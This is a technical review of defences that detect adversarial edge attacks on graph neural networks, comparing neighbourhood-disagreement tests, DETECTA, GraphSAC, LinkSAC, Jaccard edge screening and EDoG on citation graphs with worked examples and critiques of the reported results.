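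A defender also has to find normal nodes to fit the curve to. This is a minor problem with a targeted attack. Forty targets would make up only 1.6% of Cora's papers, so a curve fitted to all the papers will be close to the one for normal papers. A whole-graph attack can affect many more nodes and shift the curve.

The test detected 79.5% of the perturbed nodes on Cora, 88.5% on Citeseer and 77.5% on Polblogs, with a false-positive rate below 15% on each graph. This is a good result for a test that uses only two averages and a threshold, although a 15% rate on Cora would still mean wrongly flagging more than 350 normal papers.

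Zhang and colleagues suspect that the test works because Nettack's constraints hide the attack only at the level of the whole graph. The degree test, for example, does not measure how well a target fits in with its new neighbours. Zhang and colleagues planned to design attacks with local constraints, which would be a harder test of their detector. They limited the detection experiments to attacks on a GCN, the most vulnerable to Nettack of the three networks they studied. Both scores were worse at detecting Mettack than Nettack.

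### Testing a group of nodes together

Zhang, Regol and colleagues (2021), in *Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs*, developed the idea into two tests. One is a threshold test for a single node, and the other tests whether an attacker has corrupted a given set of nodes. Three members of the team had worked on *Node Copying for Protection Against Graph Neural Network Topology Attacks* (2020), which presents a method for correcting the predictions for attacked nodes. That method assumes that the defender already knows which nodes were attacked, an assumption that a detector would remove.

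According to Xu and colleagues, the single-node test uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence of a node's neighbourhood. For a set of n distributions with average m, this is

JS = (1/n) × Σ_j D(p_j ‖ m).

The four neighbours in the worked example have an average of (0.5, 0.5), and their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.37. With two classes, this divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. Networks differ in how confident their predictions are, and the limit makes a few extremely confident predictions less likely to dominate the ranking. If the neighbours' probabilities were 0.999 and 0.001 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, prox2 would rise from 1.17 to 4.60, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence would rise only to 0.69.

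The group test compares two samples of nodes. Xu and colleagues describe it as based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a general measure of how much two samples differ. In its standard form,

MMD² = mean of k(x, x′) + mean of k(y, y′) − 2 × mean of k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are members of one sample, y and y′ are members of the other, and k is a kernel, a function that returns a high value for similar members. If the samples come from the same distribution, members resemble each other as much across the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. To judge a result, researchers usually shuffle the members between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled samples give a value as large.

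Testing a group can reveal an attack that is too weak to show in any single node. Suppose the attack raises each target's score by half a standard deviation. A threshold that flags 5% of normal nodes would catch only about 13% of the targets. But the average score of 40 such targets would be 3.2 standard errors above normal, and a test of that average would detect the group about 94% of the time at the same false-positive rate. MMD can also detect other differences, such as an unusual spread of scores around a normal average.

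These figures assume that the 40 scores are independent. Scores of nearby nodes are likely to be correlated, because the nodes share neighbours, and correlation makes a group test less reliable than calculated. The choice of kernel also matters. On other kinds of data, MMD has failed to distinguish adversarial inputs from natural ones with a standard Gaussian kernel but has succeeded with one learned from the data.

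The group test requires a set of suspects, and a positive result doesn't reveal which members the attacker targeted. A defender who tried many possible sets would find some that looked suspicious by chance. The test is most useful when the set is chosen using information from outside the graph, for example the accounts of one customer or all the nodes that joined a network in the same week.

Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to a real network of Bitcoin transactions, where an edge attack is plausible. Someone who wants to hide money laundering can make extra payments that change the neighbourhood of a suspicious account, so that a graph network classifies it as harmless. Unlike papers in a citation graph, two accounts may be linked many times, once for each payment between them. An ordinary adjacency matrix records only one edge for all these payments, which affects the tests.

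### How DETECTA sharpens the differences

The 2019 and 2021 tests compare predictions that have already been averaged over the graph, which can hide a false neighbour. With the plain average of the earlier example, linking a B node to the A target changes the B node's prediction to (0.2, 0.8) if it has three B neighbours and to (0.33, 0.67) if it has one. The KL divergence between this prediction and a true neighbour's (0.9, 0.1), averaged over both directions, is 1.25 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. False neighbours with few links, which some attacks seem to favour, are therefore harder for these tests to detect.

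DETECTA, the method of Xu and colleagues, tries to undo this smoothing before it measures disagreement. It works in three steps.

**The surrogate model.** In DETECTA, the defender trains the linear model softmax(Â²XW). It has the same form as Nettack's surrogate but is trained on the poisoned graph. The trained weights W give the table Z = XW, which scores each paper on every topic using only that paper's own words. Softmax turns row u of Z into probabilities, written Z_s(u). False edges can affect these probabilities only through W, because the calculation includes no neighbours.

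**The random walks.** A paper's own words may be ambiguous, so DETECTA also gathers evidence from papers around it. For each neighbour u of the node under examination, it finds the topic c that the surrogate predicts for u, then calculates how much each of u's own neighbours w contributes to that prediction:

e(u, w) = Â(u,u) Â(u,w) Z(w,c) + Â(u,w) (ÂZ)(w,c).

The first term is the contribution of w's words in a single step. The second covers whatever reaches u through w in the last step, including the words of w's neighbours. Summing e(u, w) over all of u's neighbours and adding a term for u's own words gives exactly the surrogate's score for topic c at u before softmax.

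DETECTA converts these contributions into probabilities of moving from u to each neighbour. It then starts ten random walks of three steps from u. Each walk that visits v₁, v₂ and v₃ gives u the features

R(u) = Z_s(u) + 0.8 Z_s(v₁) + 0.64 Z_s(v₂) + 0.512 Z_s(v₃),

and DETECTA averages the results of the ten walks. The weights shrink by a factor of 0.8 at each step, so distant papers count for less.

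Suppose a true neighbour's words are almost uninformative, giving probabilities of (0.55, 0.45). A walk from it visits papers at (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.1). The weighted sum is (2.24, 0.71), which raises A's share from 55% to 76%. Suppose also that a false neighbour starts from (0.45, 0.55) and its walk visits papers with the reverse probabilities. Its features become (0.71, 2.24), so the two neighbours, which were similar before the walks, are now clearly different.

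A walk from a false neighbour could pass through the target to the A papers linked to it, which would again make the difference harder to detect. The weighting makes this less likely, because an A target contributes little to the model's prediction of B for the false neighbour.

DETECTA then measures how much the features R(u) vary among a node's neighbours, but only along the first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. Xu and colleagues reason that a greedy attack keeps adding neighbours that push the target towards one wrong label, so the conflict lies mainly along a single direction. Ordinary variation between papers can go in many directions, so ignoring all but the first component removes some of this noise. In their illustration of this step, the AUC rises from 0.83 to 0.90.

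The feature version of DETECTA uses the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of R, which is the variance along the first component. The similarity version starts from a table of how alike the neighbours are,

S(i, j) = exp( −0.01 × ‖R(i) − R(j)‖² ),

and uses the largest absolute eigenvalue of that table.

The restriction to one direction helps less if the false neighbours belong to different classes. For example, a node might have four neighbours, each with features that place it entirely in one class. If two are in class A and two in class B, their total variance is 0.67, all of it along the first component. If one of the B neighbours is in a third class instead, the neighbourhood is more mixed and the total variance rises to 0.83, but the score goes down because the variance along the first component falls to 0.50.

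Xu and colleagues add an optional step that narrows the list of suspects before the random walks. It compares the surrogate's prediction for a node with the prediction from the node's own words alone, and takes the largest increase in any class's probability. If a target's words give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for classes A and B, and its neighbours change these to (0.4, 0.6), the increase is 0.5 for class B. This comparison would still work if the attacker had deleted all the true neighbours, whereas prox2 fails in that case. But it also keeps many normal nodes on the list. For example, if a paper's words are uninformative and give (0.5, 0.5), and helpful neighbours change this to (0.95, 0.05), the increase is 0.45.

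On Citeseer, keeping only the 60% of nodes with the largest increases improved the detection of Nettack's targets and saved time in proportion to the number of nodes removed. The main results below don't use this filter. Even without it, the average running time grows linearly with the number of nodes and edges.

### Results on direct attacks

Xu and colleagues compared the tests on the attacked graphs used for the autoencoder, each with 40 targets. In the table, KL is the 2019 method of Zhang and colleagues, JS is the 2021 method, and Amen is one of the older anomaly detectors.

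| Attack and graph | Amen | KL (2019) | JS (2021) | DETECTA, features | DETECTA, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, Cora | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Nettack, Cora-ML | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Nettack, Citeseer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Nettack, Pubmed | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| FGA, Cora | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| FGA, Cora-ML | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
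| FGA, Citeseer | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| FGA, Pubmed | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| IG-JSMA, Cora | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| IG-JSMA, Cora-ML | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| IG-JSMA, Citeseer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| IG-JSMA, Pubmed | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

All four disagreement tests ranked the targets far better than chance. For Nettack and FGA, the JS test did better than the KL test on every graph, and both versions of DETECTA did better than the JS test in most cases. The autoencoder's average AUC for these two attacks was only about 0.6.

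Comparing predicted labels also worked better than comparing words. Xu and colleagues tested an alternative that averages the Jaccard word overlap between a node and each of its neighbours. Its mean AUC over the four graphs was 0.76 for Nettack, 0.75 for FGA and 0.70 for IG-JSMA. Papers on the same topic often have few words in common, so low overlap is weaker evidence of an attack than a different predicted topic.

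With 40 targets, an AUC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03. Comparisons between detectors are somewhat more reliable than that because the detectors ranked the same targets, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are still too small to show that one detector is better.

The newer tests had little or no advantage against IG-JSMA. Their AUCs fell to between 0.77 and 0.86, and Amen was as good or nearly as good on every graph. The KL test, however, detected IG-JSMA about as well as Nettack and FGA. IG-JSMA doesn't target a particular wrong class, so the false neighbours it adds may come from several classes, which would weaken DETECTA's first component as in the example above. This wouldn't explain why the JS test also did worse, and the experiments don't show which classes the new neighbours belonged to.

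The KL test also did worse here than in the 2019 study. On Citeseer, Zhang and colleagues detected 88.5% of targets at a false-positive rate of 15%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.87 if the ROC curve is two straight lines through that point. Xu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.78. They used different data splits and a budget two edges smaller per target, which leaves less disagreement to detect.

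### Where the improvement comes from

Xu and colleagues tested the random walks and the variance measure separately on Citeseer. They applied the two earlier measures to features from the walks, and they replaced DETECTA's walks with ordinary two-step averages, Â²XW.

| Measure of disagreement | Features it compares | Nettack | FGA | IG-JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | original | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
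| KL | random walks | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| JS | original | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| JS | random walks | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| First component | two-step averages | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| First component | random walks | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Most of the improvement comes from the walks. With features from the walks, the JS measure and the first component had almost the same average AUC over the three attacks (0.87). The first component was slightly better for Nettack and slightly worse for FGA. With two-step averages instead, the first component did worse than the original JS test for Nettack and much worse for FGA.

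These results also fit the suspicion that averaging hides false edges from an autoencoder, since replacing the averages with walks raised the AUC by 0.08 for Nettack and 0.12 for FGA. The comparison is imperfect because the walks combine probabilities while the averages combine raw scores. Still, it supports the idea that a detector should examine the neighbours before the network mixes their features.

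In another test on Citeseer, the feature version had an AUC of 0.825 without any walk and 0.881 with two-step walks. The neighbours' words alone are therefore enough for a fairly good detector, and a short walk adds most of the remaining improvement.

### Does the similarity version measure disagreement?

The similarity version has the highest scores for Nettack and FGA on most graphs, but the score it gives a node depends on how many neighbours the node has, even when they agree completely. If a node has four identical neighbours, every entry of S is 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 4. Adding a fifth identical neighbour raises the eigenvalue to 5.

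Disagreement has a much smaller effect on the score, and it lowers the score when it should raise it. With walks of three steps, the entries of any R(u) add up to 2.95, so the squared distance between two neighbours is at most 17.4. Their similarity is exp(−0.01 × squared distance), which is therefore at least 0.84. Four neighbours split into two completely opposed pairs have a score of 2 + 2 × 0.84 = 3.68, which is lower than the score of four neighbours that agree and far lower than that of five.

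As printed, the similarity version ranks nodes mainly by their number of neighbours. This can still detect an attack, because Nettack and FGA mostly insert edges, and with a budget equal to the target's degree they can nearly double that degree. Xu and colleagues observe that this version works better on nodes with many neighbours, and that such nodes are often the ones targeted. They attribute the better performance to the richer feature space that more neighbours provide, but a simpler explanation is that the formula itself depends mainly on the number of neighbours.

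Xu and colleagues' baselines don't include a plain count of each node's links, which would show how much of the AUC comes from degree. The results for IG-JSMA are harder to explain by degree. That attack had the same budget, yet the similarity version did worse against it, which degree could explain only if IG-JSMA deleted more edges or made fewer changes to the targets themselves. The criticism would also be much weaker if the program that produced the results centred the table S by subtracting the row and column averages. This is standard when computing principal components from similarities, and it gives a score of zero to neighbours that all agree.

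The feature version doesn't have this problem, because a covariance matrix measures spread around an average. If a node's neighbours are all identical, adding more like them leaves the score at zero. The feature version's AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94 for Nettack and FGA are therefore the better evidence that disagreement itself reveals a direct attack. They are still higher than the 2021 test's in seven of the eight comparisons.

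### Related work in 2026

Recent research on graph attacks focuses more on resisting them than on identifying the nodes they affect. *TopFeaRe* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing defences into methods that clean the graph and methods that make the model more robust. It has no separate category for detecting attacked nodes, although some cleaning methods compare linked nodes. The idea also appears in defences against backdoors, such as in the matching objective of *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*.

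*Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (July 2026) instead lets the defender request the true labels of a few nodes. The attacker can create deceptive nodes, and the algorithm is designed to identify a large share of them with as few label requests as possible. The algorithm has mathematical guarantees for general graphs, which the disagreement tests lack.

The number of questions depends on the graph's vertex expansion, which is high if every small set of nodes has many outside neighbours relative to its size. If some sets connect to the rest of the graph through only a few nodes, expansion is low and an attacker can hide new nodes in those sets more easily.

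The results don't carry over directly to Nettack, whose targets are genuine nodes with false edges. But true labels would help with the main weakness of prox1, prox2 and DETECTA, which is that an unattacked paper between two fields can look just like an attacked one. A defender could use the disagreement scores to decide which papers to check first. If a flagged paper's true label matches the prediction, the paper may cite two fields, or the attack on it may have failed. If the label differs, the defender would next examine the paper's edges.

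## GraphSAC: predicting each node's label from random samples

GraphSAC (Ioannidis and colleagues, 2019) compares a node's known label with the label predicted from its surroundings, whereas the disagreement tests compare the node's neighbours with each other. GraphSAC puts the nodes whose two labels differ most at the top of its ranking. To stop false labels from distorting the predictions, it repeats them many times, each time using a small random sample of the labelled nodes.

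Both ideas predate GraphSAC. *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Valko, 2011) combined label prediction on graphs with the search for cases whose label is unusual given their other attributes. The sampling comes from RANSAC, an image-analysis technique that fits a shape to a few random data points and accepts the shape if enough of the other points lie close to it.

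### The algorithm

GraphSAC takes a graph and a label for every node. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw a small set of nodes at random and ignore all other labels.
2. Spread the labels of the drawn nodes along the edges, so that every node gets a probability for each class.
3. Compare these predictions with the known labels of all nodes. Keep the draw if more than half the predictions are correct, and discard it otherwise.
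4. After 50 draws, average the predictions from the draws that passed.
5. Score each node by the cross-entropy between its averaged prediction and its known label, and rank the nodes.

For a node n with known label y, the cross-entropy is simply

score(n) = −ln p_n(y),

where p_n(y) is the averaged probability of that label. The less the surroundings support the label, the higher the score.

Step 2 uses personalised PageRank, which follows random walks that start at a drawn node, move to a random neighbour at each step and sometimes jump back to the start. A paper gets a high probability for a topic if walks from drawn papers on that topic often visit it. Ioannidis and colleagues write this and similar methods as

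f = h(A) Y, with h(A) = Σ_t α_t ( D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) )^t.

Y has a row for each node and a column for each class. Each drawn node has a 1 in the column for its class, and all other entries are 0. D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. The power t spreads labels t steps along the edges, and α_t sets the weight of labels from that distance. The formula doesn't use word features, so GraphSAC can run on Polblogs, which has none. The time for one draw grows linearly with the number of edges, and the draws can run in parallel.

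Suppose a target paper labelled A has several false B neighbours and gets probabilities for A and B of (0.4, 0.6) in one draw and (0.2, 0.8) in another. A third draw gives (0.7, 0.3) but fails the accuracy test, so it is discarded. The average of the two remaining draws is (0.3, 0.7), so the target's score is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. An ordinary paper labelled A with probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.11, and one between two fields with probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.69.

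### How many draws contain no attacked node

If an attacker targets ten papers in the full Cora graph of 2,708 and each draw takes 100 papers, the chance that a draw contains no attacked paper is

C(2698, 100) / C(2708, 100) ≈ (1 − 100/2708)^10 ≈ 0.69,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k papers from n. About 34 of the 50 draws would therefore be free of attacked papers. Most of the others would contain just one.

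| Attacked papers | Papers per draw | Draws without an attacked paper | Expected number in 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 69% | 34 |
| 40 | 100 | 22% | 11 |
| 10 | 500 | 13% | 6 |
| 135 (5% of the graph) | 100 | 0.5% | 0.3 |

Small samples are more likely to contain no attacked papers, but they give the method fewer labels. In tests with false labels on Citeseer, the AUC rose as the samples grew. Ioannidis and colleagues don't state the sample size for their test on Nettack, so the 100 used here is only an illustration.

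### What the two theorems bound

The first theorem concerns the filter in step 3. It compares the predictions GraphSAC would make after infinitely many draws with those it would make if no draw contained anomalous nodes. The difference depends on how often the filter accepts draws that contain such nodes and on how much those draws change the predictions.

The factor printed in the theorem multiplies by the number of contaminated sets once too often, which makes it absurdly large for a graph like Cora. Simple counting gives the right weight. If the filter keeps all the clean draws and a share q of the contaminated ones, the contaminated draws make up

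0.31q / (0.69 + 0.31q)

of the average in the Cora example. This is 31% if the filter rejects nothing and 19% if it catches half of them.

The second theorem bounds the error from using a limited number of draws. The main term of the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. For Cora with 50 draws, the bound on the expected error is about 35 in spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch a vector of length one). The full table of predictions has a norm of at most 52, so the bound guarantees very little. Reducing it to a tenth of that maximum would take about 1,700 draws. In practice, the ranking seems to stabilize with far fewer, since the AUC on Citeseer with 80 false labels was stable around the default of 50 draws.

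*Unveiling Anomalous Nodes via Random Sampling and Consensus on Graphs*, a shorter version that Ioannidis, Berberidis and Giannakis published in 2021, merges the two results into one bound. This bound is one constant times the chance that a contaminated draw passes, plus another constant divided by the number of draws. For the proof, they refer to the 2019 paper, but the bound there falls only as one over the square root of the number of draws.

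### Scores on Nettack's targets

Ioannidis and colleagues tested GraphSAC on the same ten Nettack targets per graph as the older detectors.

| Graph | AUC of GraphSAC | Lead over the next best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Polblogs | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Cora | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Pubmed | 0.82 | 0.13 |

GraphSAC came first on all four graphs. But with only ten targets, an AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.08, so its leads on Citeseer and Cora could easily be due to chance. The 2021 version reports the same numbers and adds no new attack.

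GraphSAC's scores on the citation networks are close to those Xu and colleagues later measured for the 2019 neighbourhood test (0.78 to 0.83) and below those of DETECTA. The two studies used different targets and budgets, but this probably matters little, since the baselines they shared scored nearly the same in both. GraphSAC was given the true label of every node, yet it did no better than the neighbourhood test, which was given labels only for the training nodes.

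### A label for every node

GraphSAC can't score unlabelled papers, which are the ones a classifier normally has to label, because step 5 compares each prediction with a known label. The neighbourhood tests can score them because they use predicted probabilities.

Ioannidis and colleagues suggest running GraphSAC before a graph neural network to flag adversarial input. But a defender who already knew every label would hardly need the network's predictions, and an attacker would gain little by changing them.

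Using the GCN's predicted labels instead would make successful attacks harder to find than failed ones. In the earlier example, the target scores 1.20 with its true label, A. If the attack has changed the GCN's prediction to B, the target would score −ln 0.7, or 0.36, and rank below the paper between two fields.

The method makes more sense when the labels come from a source outside the graph and the defender wants to know whether the connections are genuine. For example, a public register might list each company's industry, while an attacker could fake business links between companies.

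### False labels and altered edges

Random sampling protects the predictions against false labels. If a paper is labelled with the wrong topic, the error can affect predictions for nearby papers only when the sample includes that paper. In a mislabelled cluster, most nodes have neighbours with the same false label, so comparing neighbours with each other would reveal little. A small sample contains few nodes from the cluster, and correct labels can spread into the cluster from outside. In Ioannidis and colleagues' test on mislabelled clusters, GraphSAC had an AUC of 0.97 on Cora, 0.96 on Pubmed, 0.88 on Citeseer and 0.74 on Polblogs.

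Nettack doesn't change labels, so a draw that includes one of its targets gains another correct label. But the false edges are present in every draw, because GraphSAC always spreads labels over the same adjacency matrix. If an attacker has linked an A paper to four B papers, those edges can carry B labels to it in all 50 draws, including the 34 or so counted as clean. The theorems don't cover this effect, because their ideal predictions come from clean samples on the same altered graph.

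This makes it doubtful that the filter helps detect edge attacks. The argument comes from analyzing the algorithm, and Ioannidis and colleagues did not test it.

Ten papers are 0.37% of Cora. Suppose a draw would predict 70% of the labels correctly on the clean graph. If the attack makes the predictions for all ten targets wrong, the accuracy falls to about 69.6%, still far above the 50% threshold. False edges can also affect predictions for nearby papers, but the filter would discard this draw only if the attack made more than 540 correct predictions wrong. Discarding some draws would not remove the false edges, because they are the same in every draw.

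The filter may still help discard samples that represent the topics badly. It can't do much of this on Polblogs, because the graph has only two classes and giving every blog the label of the larger class would already be correct at least half the time.

The tests with false labels also suggest that the filter matters little. On Citeseer, Ioannidis and colleagues raised the threshold to 60% and made 2,000 draws. With larger samples, the filter discarded a smaller share of the contaminated draws, yet the AUC rose. They explain that the contaminated draws that passed the filter contained too few false labels to affect the result. This is plausible, but it means that detection did not depend on the filter catching most contaminated draws.

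The detection more likely comes from the mismatch between a target's true label and the labels that reach it through the false edges. Detecting this mismatch requires neither the filter nor the random samples. A single prediction from all the labels except the node's own might find the same targets.

Another experiment in the 2019 paper supports this explanation. Ioannidis and colleagues linked each of 20 blogs in Polblogs to as many as five others, each being the blog where a random walk from the original ended. All the labels remained correct. GraphSAC's AUC was 0.81 for five-step walks and 0.91 for 30-step walks, with values of 0.85 and 0.83 for the two lengths in between. Longer walks tend to end at blogs that are less like the starting point, so the mismatch should be larger.

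The mismatch could also explain why the scores on the citation networks aren't higher. Many normal papers have surroundings that point to the wrong topic. Suppose this is true of a share e of normal papers and of every target, and that nothing else separates the targets from these papers. A target then ranks above all the other normal papers and above half of the mismatched ones, which gives

AUC = 1 − e/2.

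The error rates of Kipf and Welling's GCN on clean graphs provide a rough stand-in for e.

| Graph | GCN error on the clean graph | AUC from the formula | AUC of GraphSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.5% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Citeseer | 29.7% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Pubmed | 21.0% | 0.90 | 0.82 |

GraphSAC's scores are about 0.1 lower on each graph, and Citeseer has the lowest score in both columns. Lower scores are unsurprising because personalised PageRank ignores the words and probably makes more errors than the GCN. Some targets may also still have surroundings that support their true label. With ten targets per graph, the agreement between the columns is only suggestive.

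A direct test would be to run GraphSAC on the same attacked graphs with the filter on and off, then compare both rankings with the one from a single prediction that uses all the other labels. If the three rankings were equally good, the sampling would add nothing against edge attacks.

### Later work

Later papers mention GraphSAC without checking its scores. The surveys by Sun and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues describe the method but don't test it. Jin and colleagues also write that it filters out contaminated nodes and edges, although the algorithm never removes an edge. Xu and colleagues left it out of their 2022 comparison, perhaps because their version of the task gives the detector only a few labels. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared twelve ways of scoring edges, but not GraphSAC.

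A method from 2024 does vary the edges from draw to draw. Karaaslanli, Traganitis and Aviyente, in *Identifying Anomalous Edges with Link Sampling and Consensus*, present LinkSAC, which samples small parts of the graph instead of labels:

1. Start a random walk at some node and continue until it has visited a set number of different nodes, returning to the start with a probability of 0.1 at each step.
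2. Keep only the visited nodes and the edges between them, and train a link predictor on this subgraph.
3. Score each edge in the subgraph by how unlikely the predictor considers it.
4. Repeat until every edge has appeared in at least ten subgraphs, then take the mean or median of its scores.

A subgraph contains an edge only if the walk has visited both its ends. Two nodes connected by many short paths are likely to appear together, but a false edge often joins nodes that are otherwise far apart. The subgraphs should therefore contain a smaller share of false edges than the whole graph. LinkSAC also needs no labels.

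Karaaslanli and colleagues tested LinkSAC on a graph of Wikipedia pages and a graph of politicians' Facebook pages. They added false edges equal to 2% to 10% of the original number of edges, either at random or with an attack designed to damage methods based on random walks. In both graphs and for both kinds of false edge, LinkSAC found the false edges better than a link predictor trained once on the whole graph. The edges from the attack were harder to find than the random ones. Performance declined as the subgraphs grew from 5% to 25% of the nodes, as expected if larger subgraphs include more false edges.

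Nettack could be harder for this kind of sampling because it concentrates the false edges around one node. If a target has two true neighbours and four false ones, a walk that reaches it takes a false edge next with probability 0.9 × 4/6, or 60%. Many subgraphs that contain the target would then also contain some of its false edges. Karaaslanli and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, so it is unclear how much the sampling would help against them.

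## Detecting the altered edges and repairing the prediction

A defender can also rank edges, instead of nodes, by how likely an attacker is to have inserted them. The defender can then delete the false edges this identifies, which removes their influence on the target's label. If a detector has flagged a node but not the false edges, the defender can try to recover the label without changing the graph.

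### The Jaccard screen

Wu and colleagues based their edge screen on an experiment with a single node in Cora-ML. After a Nettack attack, a GCN assigned the node to the wrong class with a probability of 0.998. They then trained the network with a learnable weight for each edge, starting from the attacked graph, and it assigned the node to the correct class with a probability of 0.912. The learned weights were low for most of the edges to papers that shared no words with the target, and the attack had added all of those edges.

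Learning a weight for every edge adds many parameters, so they replaced it with a fixed rule based on the Jaccard score,

J(u, v) = (words in both u and v) / (words in either).

Before training, the screen goes through the edges once and deletes those with a score of 0.

Suppose a target paper has 20 words. A true neighbour has 18 words and shares four of them with the target, so its score is 4/34, or 0.12. One false neighbour has 15 words and shares none, so the screen deletes its edge. Another false neighbour has 25 words and shares one, so its score is 1/44, or 0.02, and the screen keeps its edge.

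The screen can repair a prediction without finding every false edge. If two papers each have 20 of Cora's 1,433 words, chosen independently, they share no words about 75% of the time, so the screen would delete about three in four false edges. In the earlier two-class example, deleting three of the four false edges would raise the margin of a target with two true neighbours from −0.14 to 0.50.

Wu and colleagues attacked 40 nodes per graph and measured how many the GCN labelled correctly with and without the screen. JSMA is the version of IG-JSMA that uses plain gradients.

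| Attack | Cora-ML, no screen | Cora-ML, screen | Citeseer, no screen | Citeseer, screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 2.5% | 60.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| JSMA | 0% | 77.5% | 5.0% | 77.5% |
| IG-JSMA | 0% | 75.0% | 2.5% | 80.0% |

The screen barely changed accuracy on clean graphs, which went from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. These averages leave out runs with unusually low accuracy. Some true edges connect papers with no common words, but losing them did little harm.

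In the 2026 benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, the screen lowered the attacks' success rate only slightly. The two studies differ in their targets, attacks and models, so the gap has no single obvious cause. It may be partly because the benchmark average includes Pubmed, which has only 500 features. Two papers that each had 50 of these features, chosen independently, would share none only about 0.4% of the time, so a screen that deletes only edges with a score of 0 would find almost nothing. A higher threshold would find more false edges but also delete more true ones.

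### Turning the screen into a node score

Xu and colleagues compared DETECTA with a node score based on the same screen. The score is a node's average word overlap with its neighbours, and a low average counts as suspicious. Its AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.79 for Nettack and FGA. For IG-JSMA, they were between 0.72 and 0.79 on three graphs but only 0.54 on Cora.

These scores are modest for a method that restored so many labels in 2019, partly because mistakes affect the two tasks' scores differently. A screen can delete some true edges with little effect on accuracy, but every normal node ranked above a target lowers the AUC.

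Averaging also loses information. If a target has two true neighbours with scores of 0.12 and two false ones with scores of 0, its average is 0.06. A normal paper whose four neighbours each score 0.06 has the same average, although none of its edges looks false. A normal paper whose only neighbour shares no words with it has an average of 0, so it looks more suspicious than the target.

### EDoG: predicting which edges belong

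The Jaccard score uses only the two nodes that an edge connects. *EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) also uses the rest of the graph. (This is a different team from the one behind DETECTA.) It detects only inserted edges, and it needs the attacked graph and a few known labels, but no clean copy or information about the attack. It combines three ways of scoring an edge.

Link prediction trains a logistic regression to tell linked pairs of nodes from unlinked ones. The regression uses five simple measures, such as the number of common neighbours and the similarity of the nodes' features, and a sixth measure from a two-layer GCN. An existing edge with a low predicted probability is suspicious.

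**Graph generation.** A second model learns to build small graphs one edge at a time. Its training examples are the two-hop neighbourhoods of all the nodes, most of which contain no false edge. With a single inserted edge, more than 99% of them are clean, and with the larger attacks more than 90% are. The model starts with no edges and adds the real ones in random order. At each step, a GCN computes a representation θ for every node from the edges added so far, and the model scores each pair that it has not yet linked:

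s(u, v) = θ_uᵀ W θ_v, P(u, v) = exp s(u, v) / Σ exp s,

where W is a trained matrix and the sum covers all the unlinked pairs. An edge's final score is its average over the steps before the model adds it. The GCN therefore never averages over an edge while scoring it, which avoids one of the suspected weaknesses of graph autoencoders. The training examples can still contain false edges, so one version of this model first discards the half of the edges that the link predictor finds most suspicious.

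**Outlier detection.** The third method predicts a class for every node and describes each edge by the mix of classes around its two ends. A one-class support vector machine, which learns the region where most examples lie, then scores how unusual each edge is.

EDoG averages the scores of the two versions of the generation model. It includes the outlier score only if the two ends of an edge have more than six links between them.

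The outlier test addresses what Xu, Yu and colleagues call the "collective power of malicious edges". One edge from a class A paper to a class B paper looks out of place. With several such edges, the target looks like a paper that normally links to class B, so each false edge makes the others more plausible. The same effect made four false edges easier to predict than the true ones in the earlier autoencoder example. The outlier test checks for the mixture of classes instead, which becomes easier to detect as the attacker adds edges.

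The results for direct attacks on Cora show both effects. The table gives AUCs for ranking edges, grouped by the target's degree.

| Target's degree | Link prediction | Outlier test | EDoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| 5 to 10 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 11 to 15 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Above 15 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

The attacker could insert as many edges as the target already had, so the targets with the most edges also received the most false ones. For these targets, the link predictor usually scored the false edges as more plausible than ordinary ones. The outlier test did very well, but averaging its score with the others lost most of its advantage.

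The outlier test could reach its high AUC without separating a target's false edges from its true ones. All edges at a node share the description of that end, so an attacked node's true edges may look almost as unusual as its false ones. Suppose a target has 12 true and 12 false edges, and the test ranks all 24 highest, in random order. The AUC would still be above 0.99, because the 12 true edges are a tiny share of Cora's 5,429. The test resembles the disagreement tests for nodes and may be better at locating the target than at showing which edges to delete.

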